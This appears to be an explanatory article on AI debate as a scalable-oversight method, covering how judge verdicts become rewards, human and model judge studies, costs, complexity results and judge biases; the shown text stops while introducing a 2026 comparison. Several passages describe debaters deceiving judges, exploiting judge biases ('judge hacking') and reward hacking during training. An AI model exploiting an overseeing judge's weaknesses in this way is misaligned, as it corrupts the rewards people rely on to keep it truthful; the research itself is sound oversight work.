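# Human judges and learned judge models in AI debate training

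## How a judge's verdict becomes reward in debate training

Debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot settle without help. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue opposing positions, a judge decides which of them is right, and training adjusts the debaters to win more often. The judge can be a person or another AI system, and in most designs it knows less or reasons less well than the debaters. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

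The usual alternative to debate is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they prefer, and that prediction becomes the reward, the number the first model is trained to increase. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that when people can't, RLHF trains a model merely to sound truthful. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to expose the mistakes, but the judge still sets the reward, so a mistaken verdict rewards the wrong debater.

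### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the method in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Both agents learn by self-play, in which a system practises against a copy of itself, as AlphaZero did at Go.

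"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One agent proposes Alaska and its opponent proposes Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. The agent for Alaska objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the agent for Bali answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of objection and reply until one side has nothing left to say that would change the outcome, without surveying every destination.

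All of this depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hoped, debaters will settle into strategies that neither can improve on alone, with both telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They presented it as an empirical claim that might hold for some questions and judges but not others. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from the same year, raised two doubts that remain unresolved: whether the claim holds beyond easily fact-checkable statements, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are much better than they are at persuasion and deception.

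Some of the optimism about debate came from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Here a fast algorithm *H*, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question *q*, takes the place of the human judge. On its own, *H* can answer questions in the class P. If an AI system supplies a candidate answer *x* for *H* to check, the questions it can answer expand to the class NP. If an opponent can then raise any objection *y*, the condition for winning becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), meaning that some answer survives every objection. With polynomially many turns, debate can answer every question in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in turn-limited Go and which most computer scientists believe is a far larger class. The result assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge applies *H* without error. Irving and colleagues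 called it only an analogy, and it cannot show that people judge well enough.

The paper's one formal experiment used images of handwritten digits instead of language. The judge was a small image classifier, trained beforehand to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit that it had to name in advance. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the judge was 48.2% accurate on random pixels, and the honest debater won on 85.2% of images.

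In that experiment, a search algorithm chose the untrained debaters' moves by testing them against the judge, whose weights stayed fixed. With enough search, a dishonest debater found particular weak spots in even this toy judge. The judge's errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and a 5 easily passed for an 8. The researchers suspected the rule that debaters could reveal only non-zero pixels, since an honest debater could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

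### One training step

The 2018 game is symmetric, but in training experiments on mathematics in 2026, one debater (the proposer) answered the question and the other (the critic) attacked the answer.

Suppose the question is how many positive divisors 360 has. The proposer writes a solution and answers 24. The critic reads it and argues that the proposer has missed a case. A language model acting as judge reads the question, the solution and the critique, and votes on whether the proposer's answer is correct. The judge's vote can vary between runs, so the training program collects eight votes. If six favour the proposer, the proposer's reward is 6/8, or 0.75, and the critic receives the remaining 0.25. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used this eight-vote rule at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

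The reward calculation does not use the fact that 360 has 24 divisors. If the proposer had answered 20 and won six votes by arguing more smoothly, it would have received the same reward of 0.75.

The last stage updates the weights of the proposer and critic, but not the judge's. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how likely it is to write any given text, and an update makes text that received more reward more likely. A score of 0.75 is hard to interpret alone, because nearly every solution to that question may win. Group Relative Policy Optimisation, a common method described in *DéjàQ* (2026), therefore samples several attempts at the same question and compares their scores. If four solutions score 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the average is 0.5. The update makes the best solution more likely and the worst less likely, and leaves the middle two about as likely as before. To train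 the critic, the program can keep one solution fixed and sample several critiques of it. The proposer and critic may be a single model with two different prompts, in which case both sets of rewards change the same weights.

A win-or-lose verdict is simpler than an average of votes, but Irving and colleagues worried that it would tempt a losing debater to gamble, for example by misleading the judge, as a Go player who is behind starts a large fight. Michael and colleagues, whose debaters were people competing on a leaderboard, asked the judge for a probability and scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to their answer. If the judge ends at 75% for one answer, the debater defending it scores about −0.42 and the opponent scores −2. A debater therefore gets a very low score when the judge ends up confident in the opposing answer.

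### Three kinds of judge

In the original proposal, a live human judge reads each debate and gives the verdict that determines the reward. Each update is therefore based directly on human judgement, including its errors, but training is slow because each reward depends on a person finishing the debate and judging it.

Irving and colleagues already doubted that people would have enough time to judge every debate. They proposed that people judge some debates and that a model trained to predict those verdicts judge most of the rest. A language model fine-tuned in this way is called a trained judge. People give their verdicts before or during the debaters' training, and the debaters' reward comes from the model's prediction of what a person would have decided. Irving and colleagues assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so they expected the predictor to need less ability,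 and therefore less data, than the debaters. They also noted that the predictor can be checked directly by showing the same debate to it and to a person and comparing the verdicts.

The judge in the example about divisors is a fixed judge, a language model that follows written instructions and whose weights don't change while the debaters train. People influence its verdicts mainly by writing those instructions. It requires no human verdicts on debates, which makes it practical to run many thousands of times but also means nobody has shown that its verdicts match a person's.

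### Training with debate and deciding with debate

The 2018 proposal uses debates to produce rewards for training, although people often encounter debate as a way to make a better decision by reading two models' arguments and then choosing. Once training is over, the system can answer without an opponent or a judge, and the method is judged by whether those answers have become more truthful.

Most of the evidence about judges comes from debates without training. For example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) measured human and model judges on debates between copies of a model with fixed weights. Such studies are much cheaper than training runs and can show how accurate a judge is on the arguments that debaters produce today, but not how well that accuracy holds up after thousands of updates have selected for whatever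 arguments the judge rewards. Carro and colleagues call it judge hacking when debaters learn to exploit the judge's biases.

### What researchers compare debate with

To find out whether the opponent helps, researchers running human studies compare debate with consultancy, which has no opponent. Michael and colleagues gave the judge a single expert, the consultant, who argued for the correct answer half of the time and for a wrong answer otherwise. The judge could question the consultant for as many rounds as seemed worthwhile, and the consultant had twice a debater's space in each round, so that the judge received as much text as in a debate. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, since the consultant must try to mislead the judge in half of all sessions, while an ordinary assistant might mislead its user now and then. A win over consultancy therefore does not by itself show that debate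 would beat an ordinary assistant.

Training experiments have two comparisons of their own, and a common form of the training objective shows how they relate. As *DéjàQ* gives it, training seeks weights θ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* is what the model π writes, and *r* is the reward. The other term penalizes the model, with weight β, for diverging from a reference version of itself. The comparisons differ in where *r* comes from.

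In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model's judgement supplies the reward. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) distinguishes training a reward model on a language model's preferences from taking each reward directly from the language model during training. In the statistical terms of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), RLAIF replaces the probability that a person prefers an output with an AI system's estimate of it, so the results depend on how closely the two agree and how the remaining bias affects learning. Debate with a fixed judge is RLAIF plus a critic, so the natural baseline is the same judge reading only the proposer's solution. Unlike a consultant, the proposer in that baseline chooses its own answer.

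Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no judge. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), where a function checks the model's answer against the known one and gives a fixed reward for a match and nothing otherwise. For debate experiments, RLVR is an approximate ceiling because it shows what training achieves when wrong final answers never earn a reward. Debate is meant for questions that have no answer key, but researchers test it on questions that have one so they can check whether the judge was right. They keep the key out of the rewards.

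### QuALITY and the hidden story

Researchers also need a judge who is at a disadvantage. Irving and colleagues suggested using debaters who know more than the judge, rather than debaters who think better. The best-known way to do this uses a reading test, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), which has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts averaging around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). About half of the questions form a hard subset, which most readers got wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the text. Readers without a time limit scored 93.5% on the whole test.

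Michael and colleagues turned the hard questions into debates. The debaters read the science fiction story behind each question, but the judge did not. Each debater defended one of two answers, the correct one or the most tempting wrong one, and could quote short passages that the judge knew to be verbatim. General knowledge hardly helps because the stories are fiction, and in 91% of debates the judge began with 45% to 55% confidence in each answer. On average, the quotations in a debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

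The design isolates the effect of a gap in information. It does not test what happens when the judge has seen everything but cannot follow the reasoning, which is closer to the situation in the mathematics experiments. The stories are also in the public domain, so a model judge's original training data may include them, in which case they are not hidden from that judge.

### Measuring success

Three percentages are easy to confuse. Judge accuracy is how often the verdict agrees with the known answer. Answer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is correct, whatever the judge decides. A debater's win rate is how often the verdict goes its way. Suppose a proposer gives 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, and the judge accepts 45 of the correct ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Judge accuracy is then 75%, answer accuracy is 50%, and the proposer's win rate is 65%.

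| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 45 (true positives, *TP*) | 5 (false negatives, *FN*) |
| Answer wrong | 20 (false positives, *FP*) | 30 (true negatives, *TN*) |

Answer accuracy is 50%, judge accuracy is 75%, and the proposer's win rate is 65%. Training directly raises the win rate, which the proposer can increase by getting more answers right or by persuading the judge to accept more wrong ones. Answer accuracy is the figure that matters for a system that will later answer alone. It has no meaning in the QuALITY debates, where the experimenters assign the answers so that exactly one debater is right, so those studies report judge accuracy instead.

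Judge accuracy has a weakness of its own during training, because it depends on the mix of answers. Many researchers therefore prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend because it is high only when all four cells of the table look good:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{R_1 \, R_2 \, C_1 \, C_2}}$$

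Here *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the totals of the table's two rows (correct answers and wrong answers), and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the totals of its two columns (accepted and rejected).

An MCC of 1 means every verdict is right, −1 means every verdict is wrong, and a value near 0 means the judge does no better than guessing. For the table above, the numerator is 45 × 30 − 20 × 5 = 1,250 and the denominator is √(50 × 50 × 65 × 35), or about 2,385. The MCC is therefore about 0.52.

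If the proposer improves until 80 of its 100 answers are correct, and the judge still accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, judge accuracy rises from 75% to 84%, although the judge is no better at telling right from wrong. The MCC changes little, from 0.52 to 0.50. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat a falling MCC as their sign of reward hacking. The MCC is undefined in one extreme case that training can approach, where the judge accepts every answer, because both cells in the "rejects" column are then zero, which makes the denominator zero.

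## Live human judges

In human studies of debate, the judge is usually someone hired to read the arguments on a web page and choose between two answers. Researchers have to decide whom to hire, how much of the source text to show and what to reward. Those who made different choices have gotten very different results.

### How researchers collect verdicts

Recruitment usually starts with a test. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) offered a short reading test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Of the 400 people who took it, 249 scored above 90%, and 194 of those went on to judge. For a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they hired 32 freelancers from 144 applicants, favouring teachers, writers and lawyers,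 and kept the better-performing half after a pilot. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges.

Researchers also need to know that judges are reading the material. In about 10% of tasks, Parrish and colleagues paired the wrong answer with arguments or quotations from an unrelated question, which an attentive worker would notice. About 6% of workers failed these checks often enough to lose access to the task.

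Some judges only read, while others can ask questions. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge wrote up to 750 characters each round and could ask for a quotation or tell one side what it still had to prove. The website showed the debaters' replies only when both were ready, because a debater defending a wrong answer often took longer to write and the judge could have guessed the answer from the delay.

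The judge then reports a degree of confidence, and researchers try to make honest reports pay. Michael and colleagues ranked judges on a leaderboard by their average score over many debates:

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues three times and ends at 80% scores −0.47 if the favoured answer is correct and −2.47 if it is wrong. Judges get the best average score by reporting what they believe. The 0.05 penalty for each continuation is about what a judge gains by moving from 80% to 83% on the correct answer, so continuing is worthwhile only if the judge is likely to gain at least that much from another round.

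In the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues used money instead. Judges moved a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining. Fully confident judges gained 60 cents if they were right and lost 60 cents if they were wrong, while those who abstained earned 15 cents. Judges still took sides too often, and several said they disliked seeming indecisive. The researchers then changed the payments so that taking a side was worthwhile only for judges who were at least 75% sure, and told judges that abstaining was part of the job. Among judges who had read both rounds of argument, abstentions rose from 7% to 22%.

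In all three studies, judges learned how they had done after each question or debate, which helped them improve. Both this feedback and pay for accuracy require an answer key, so the judges probably worked under better conditions than real training would offer.

### The early null results

Both studies by Parrish and colleagues used hard questions from QuALITY. In the one-turn study, hired writers produced a short argument for each of two answers and attached up to three quotations from the story. Judges had 90 seconds with the full story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some also saw both the quotations and the arguments.

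Quotations improved judges' accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers had considered the best decoy. On these questions, judges were 68.0% accurate with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations added, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges who replied said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the format was the problem, because the two arguments were written independently, with no rebuttals.

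The two-turn study tested that suspicion by adding a rebuttal to each argument and giving judges up to five minutes for each judgment. Under the original payments, judges who read the arguments and rebuttals chose correctly 72.2% of the time and wrongly 20.7%, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% for judges who saw only the story and quotations. The difference was not statistically significant, and it nearly disappeared when judges had a stronger reason to abstain. Poor writing probably doesn't explain the result, since the researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average and found that most rebuttals addressed their target. But they noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, allowed a reasonable case on both sides.

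### Expert debaters and a judge who cannot read the story

Michael and colleagues got a positive result from the same collection of questions. Judges were 84% accurate across 154 debates between people, compared with 74% across 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The researchers estimated that a perfect judge would reach about 92.5%, because some questions were flawed or ambiguous.

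Judges did badly in consultancy because they struggled to tell when a single consultant was lying. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Consultancy judges scored −1.24 on average, worse than the −1 they would have earned by declaring 50% confidence at the start and stopping. Debate judges averaged −0.89.

Judges' confidence was also more reliable in debates. Calibration error, the average gap between how confident judges were and how often they were right, was 0.11 for final verdicts in debates and 0.17 in consultancies. But when debate judges reported at least 95% confidence, they were right only 88% of the time. If these reports set the rewards, such confident mistakes would be the most damaging, because the debater with the correct answer would score −4.3 or lower each time.

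The researchers read the debates that judges got wrong to find out why, and often found several causes in one debate. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Requiring a second round would prevent judges from stopping that early. These percentages come from only about two dozen debates, so they are more useful for identifying what goes wrong than for estimating how often it does.

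The main comparison has weaknesses too. The 10-point gap only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.04). The team began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy in June, and the mix of participants changed in between. Six of the 19 participants were members of the research team.

### Why the results differed

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues |
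|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | Full text for 90 seconds | Full text for up to 5 minutes | Debaters' quotations only |
| Length of debate | One argument each | One argument and one rebuttal each | Until the judge stops it |
| Judge can ask questions | No | No | Yes |
| Comparison | Quotations without arguments | Quotations without arguments | Consultancy |

Michael and colleagues considered the judge's access to the story the most important factor. A judge who can skim the text may learn more from it than from the arguments, and so largely ignore the arguments. They also thought an open-ended debate discourages lying, because the opponent may always get another chance to reply.

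The last row of the table matters at least as much. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments add anything to well-chosen quotations, while Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposed experts are better than one unreliable expert. A "no" to the first question is compatible with a "yes" to the second. Nobody in the later experiment judged from quotations alone, so we can't tell how much of the 84% accuracy came from the arguments. Debate's advantage didn't come from quoting more of the story, though, since debaters revealed only 3.5% of it on average and consultants revealed 5.8%.

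All of this evidence comes from debates between people. Michael and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as the debater and found no clear difference in judge accuracy between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%), largely because the model quoted little and was poor at deception. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result may not hold for newer models. The human debaters were meant to stand in for stronger systems, but they had not been trained over thousands of updates to learn which arguments mislead a particular judge.

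### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the story debates started with no view about the answer, but a person supervising a capable AI system often knows the system's answer and that the system is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people in that position. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes.

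In one study, 106 freelancers each received 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always correct, and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research, without help from AI, they gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their checking.

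The guidance did not make participants more accurate. Those who had it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants could have done as well by accepting every answer without research. On average, research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The research still had some value, because their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for correct ones. In written explanations, participants often said they had found nothing to contradict the model and had taken this as support.

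Some of that increase is reasonable. If a source is usually right and an honest search finds no objection, people should become slightly more confident in it, even though this will sometimes raise their confidence in a wrong answer. Every participant saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research, so the experiment cannot separate bias from sensible deference, or from the difficulty of checking surgical questions in 20 minutes. Whatever the cause, a judge who defers to the model during training will reward its mistakes.

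Recchia and colleagues suspect that deference also explains an encouraging result from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. In the transcripts from a test of factual knowledge, people who reached the correct answer had written an average of 4.5 messages, against 5.6 for those who didn't. This fits with people answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest, although easy questions would also produce short conversations.

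Neither of these experiments tested full debate, but in a pilot with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues showed some participants a single AI-written argument for each answer. Those participants were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. Longer debates may do more to correct mistaken beliefs. Carro and colleagues found that three-round debates raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% when about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on people recruited for their mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19.

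### What human verdicts would cost

Suppose a training run has 500 steps with 256 debates in each, and one person judges each debate, for a total of 128,000 verdicts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, paid participants in a study of rhetoric $4.50 for an expected 15 minutes, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict. At the base rate, the training run's verdicts would take 32,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work, and cost $576,000.

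The true cost could be lower, because those 15 minutes included a practice round and a questionnaire, and the COVID-19 judges needed only about 11 minutes per task. It could also be much higher, because one verdict is a noisy reward. Collecting eight votes per debate, as in the example about the divisors of 360, would raise the cost to $4.6 million. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that making debate training work would probably require feedback from many people and as much investment as companies put into RLHF.

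Time may be harder to find than money. Each update changes what the debaters write, so a verdict is most useful if it arrives before the next update. If verdicts take a day and training waits for them, 500 steps take 500 days. If training instead continues with an update every ten minutes, each verdict applies to debaters that are 144 updates out of date. It may reward an argument the current debaters would no longer make, and it cannot penalise tricks they have learned since. Hiring enough people to judge all 256 debates at once would shorten the wait, but even at 15 minutes a step, 500 steps would take 125 hours of round-the-clock judging.

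Long tasks make live human judging even harder. Kenton and colleagues call fast human judgement "hopelessly impractical" for AI agents that can use millions of tokens in a single attempt at a task. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one million tokens, assuming three-quarters of a word per token. Kenton and colleagues would have people design the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of judging each attempt.

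### Can a judge read only a small part of the debate?

Theorists respond to the problem of length by arguing that a good debate should lead the judge to the one place that matters. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for yes-or-no questions about an *n*-bit input. Two debaters take turns writing messages. The judge then looks up individual bits of the input or the messages, choosing each one based on the bits already seen. The *debate query complexity* of a question, DQC(*f*), is the smallest number of bits the judge must look up, regardless of the debate's length, under a protocol in which the honest debater can always force the right verdict.

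Their main theorem is

$$\mathsf{PSPACE/poly} = \{f : \mathrm{DQC}(f) \le O(\log n)\}$$

The class on the left is roughly PSPACE, the class from the 2018 proposal, with some extra information allowed for each input size. So if debate can settle a question efficiently, the judge needs to look up only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

The proof relies on cross-examination. Suppose checking the whole debate would take a circuit of *m* logic gates. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. Her opponent, Bob, points to a gate where she made a mistake. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ *m* bits, and three more bits for the gate's output and its two inputs. For a million gates, the total is about 23 bits.

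Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that an input of a million bits takes around 20 queries, however difficult the problem is. That figure is better read as a minimum, since any question that depends on every bit of the input needs at least that many. If the checking circuit has *n*² gates, where *n* is the number of input bits, the same method needs about 43 queries.

The theorem assumes that the judge follows a fixed procedure that the debaters can write out in full, and never makes a mistake in the final check. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the faulty gate. Real judges miss clear arguments, as the story debates showed, and deciding whether a quotation supports an interpretation is much harder than reading a bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list human value judgements and debaters with limited computing power among their open problems.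 The bound also makes each verdict quicker but doesn't reduce the number of verdicts training needs. At one minute each, the 128,000 verdicts in the illustration would still take more than 2,100 hours.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers debates in which the debaters have to consult human judgement to find the flaw. It models that judgement as a black box, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Alice breaks a claim into smaller ones, Bob chooses one to dispute, and they repeat this for *d* levels until a person can judge what is left. Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counted in its favour, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by picking one of them at random. Over five levels,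 the guaranteed chance falls to 1 in 1,024.

In general, if Bob's chance at each level is 1/ρ, finding the flaw reliably takes on the order of ρ^*d* queries to human judgement. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol limited to black-box queries can do substantially better. When *d* grows with log *n*, as it does in their standard setting, the number of queries grows as a power of *n*, much faster than the logarithmic growth in the earlier theorem.

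## Fixed language-model judges compared with people

A fixed judge avoids most of the delay and cost of human verdicts, but its accuracy depends on how researchers prompt it and on what information it already has about the question.

### From transcript to verdict

The prompt for a fixed judge contains the question, the competing answers, the debate transcript and instructions for reading it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debaters could quote from a story that the judge could not see. A program labelled each quotation as verified or unverified. The prompt told the judge to trust only verified quotations, but the judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

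A prompt can also include worked examples. When Khan and colleagues added up to four earlier debates with the correct answers, GPT-4-Turbo became about 6 percentage points more accurate, but the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate.

Whether the judge names a winner immediately or writes out its reasoning first, a program has to find the verdict in the judge's text, and mistakes at this step are easy to miss. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), pairs of model judges argued over which of two responses was better. When the program could not find a verdict in a judge's first reply, it recorded a vote for response A, and it did not count how often this happened. In debate training, the same rule would reward whichever debater was labeled A.

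Researchers who want a probability instead of a choice can get one in two ways. They can ask the judge to write a number, as Carro and colleagues did with a scale from 0 to 100. Or they can look at the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible next tokens. If ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the logarithms of the probabilities for the tokens "A" and "B", the judge's probability for answer A is

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A} + e^{\ell_B}}$$

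A model that gives 60% to "A", 20% to "B" and the rest to other tokens therefore counts as 75% confident in A.

By default, neither a judge model's token probabilities nor its stated confidence reliably shows whether its verdict is correct. GPT-4-Turbo's token probabilities were overconfident, while people who judged the same debates were underconfident. In some cases the model was more than 98% confident even though it reversed its verdict when Khan and colleagues swapped the order of the answers. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, stated an average confidence above 93 in every condition Carro and colleagues tested, including one where only 28% of its verdicts were correct.

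Repeated sampling, as in Kenton and colleagues' eight-vote reward, avoids asking the judge for a probability. It can also improve accuracy. Khan and colleagues gained about 4 points by taking the majority of three votes from GPT-4-Turbo, but further votes added nothing. By comparison, if a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three votes is right 78% of the time.

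Repeated votes from one model tend to contain the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that errors in repeated votes had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.71 for judges in the MiniMax family and 0.94 to 0.97 for judges in the Qwen3 family. They modelled the judge's chance of being right as varying between questions according to a beta distribution. Under that model, with a correlation of 0.7, taking the majority of three votes raises a judge's accuracy only from 70% to 70.4%. With a correlation of 0.95, eight votes would be unanimous about 95% of the time, so most rewards would be 0 or 1 even though eight votes allow values in between.

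### Position and length

A judge has a position bias if its verdict depends on which side comes first, and a verbosity bias if it favours longer text. Yang and colleagues measured both in eight model judges, using LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of responses designed to mislead judges. They reversed the order of each pair and counted how often the verdict changed. To test for verbosity bias, they padded responses with the same harmless filler.

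| Judge | Verdicts changed by reversing the order | Verbosity bias |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.0% | 54.7% |
| MiniMax models | 11.7% to 14.7% | about 13% |

Across the eight models, more accurate judges changed their verdicts less often when the order of a pair was swapped (correlation −0.96). But even MiniMax-M2.7, the newest of its family in the audit, changed 14.7% of its verdicts. A judge that changes its verdict is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy on those pairs is 50%, the same as random guessing.

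LLMBar contains responses to instructions, so these rates may not carry over to debates. In Carro and colleagues' debates, the order of the arguments mattered much more for some small models. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, chose correctly 83.3% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. Order had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model from Anthropic.

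Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among debaters told to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, and GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, favoured the longer arguments. They therefore asked every debater for 100 words and rejected arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.

Each debate was judged twice, with the debaters in opposite orders, to offset the effect of position. Averaging the two verdicts stops either side from benefiting from its place in the transcript, but it doesn't recover information that the judge missed. Swapping the order is also harder when a critic responds to a proposer's solution, because the critique makes little sense before the solution.

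### Model debaters and the hidden story

Michael and colleagues found no clear advantage for debate over consultancy when GPT-4 argued about the QuALITY stories. Khan and colleagues used the same stories with stronger debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a prompted model selected the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds. The test set had 47 questions, and 21 people served as judges. During a training period before the test, the researchers removed annotators who disagreed too often with the others or explained their verdicts poorly.

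| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both people and the model, compared with seeing only the question and answers. People remained 12 points ahead, and their confidence was more useful. In debates without questions from the judge, people gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

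Selecting for persuasiveness helped debaters with the correct answer more than their opponents, so judges became more accurate. In consultancy, it made judges less accurate. But choosing the best of 16 drafts applies much weaker pressure than training, and a model can only win this way with arguments it was already fairly likely to write.

The earlier human debates left open whether judges learned more from the arguments or from the quotations. GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately from quotations alone, less accurately from quotations and arguments together, and least accurately from arguments alone. The prose around the quotations apparently made it easier for the debater with the wrong answer to mislead the judge. Model judges' accuracy peaked after one or two rounds of debate. These tests used only model judges, and people may respond differently, since some of Michael and colleagues' human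 judges made mistakes because they stopped after one round.

### Disputed claims about COVID-19

Judges know almost nothing about the stories before the debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* instead tested judges on a familiar subject, public health. People already have opinions about it, and models have been trained on text about it. The study used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, argued that each claim was true or false and could cite sources, including unreliable ones that supported the false side. Each judge gave a verdict before and after three rounds.

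Human accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. People with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic ended 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, partly because consultancy made them less accurate. For sceptics, the advantage was about 5 points, which could be due to chance.

The comparison also favours debate, because all 68 participants judged consultancies first and only 51 went on to judge debates. The researchers chose those 51, giving preference to people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. Judges' accuracy was similar at the start of both sets of sessions, so the chosen participants probably didn't know much more about COVID-19. But they may have been more careful readers, and they had more practice.

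After debate, models without special instructions were about as accurate as people. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, 70.7%. Accuracy rose to 77.3% when the researchers gave GPT-4o personas copied from the participants, including their age, politics and beliefs about the pandemic, and to 78.5% when the debaters could also see the persona. It isn't obvious why the personas helped, since they add no facts about the disease and about half of them were sceptics. GPT-4o was both debater and judge in these sessions, so there was no gap in ability between them.

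The same researchers tested models, but no people, on 184 claims about climate change. Those results can show whether debate helps models on another topic, but not how models compare with people. About 80% of the climate claims were true, so a judge could also score well by accepting nearly all of them.

### People and newer models on the same debates

Carro and colleagues provide the most recent comparison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about science and technology, with three turns of up to 100 words for each side. A total of 507 people took part across all conditions, including some in which judges worked in groups, and none could look anything up.

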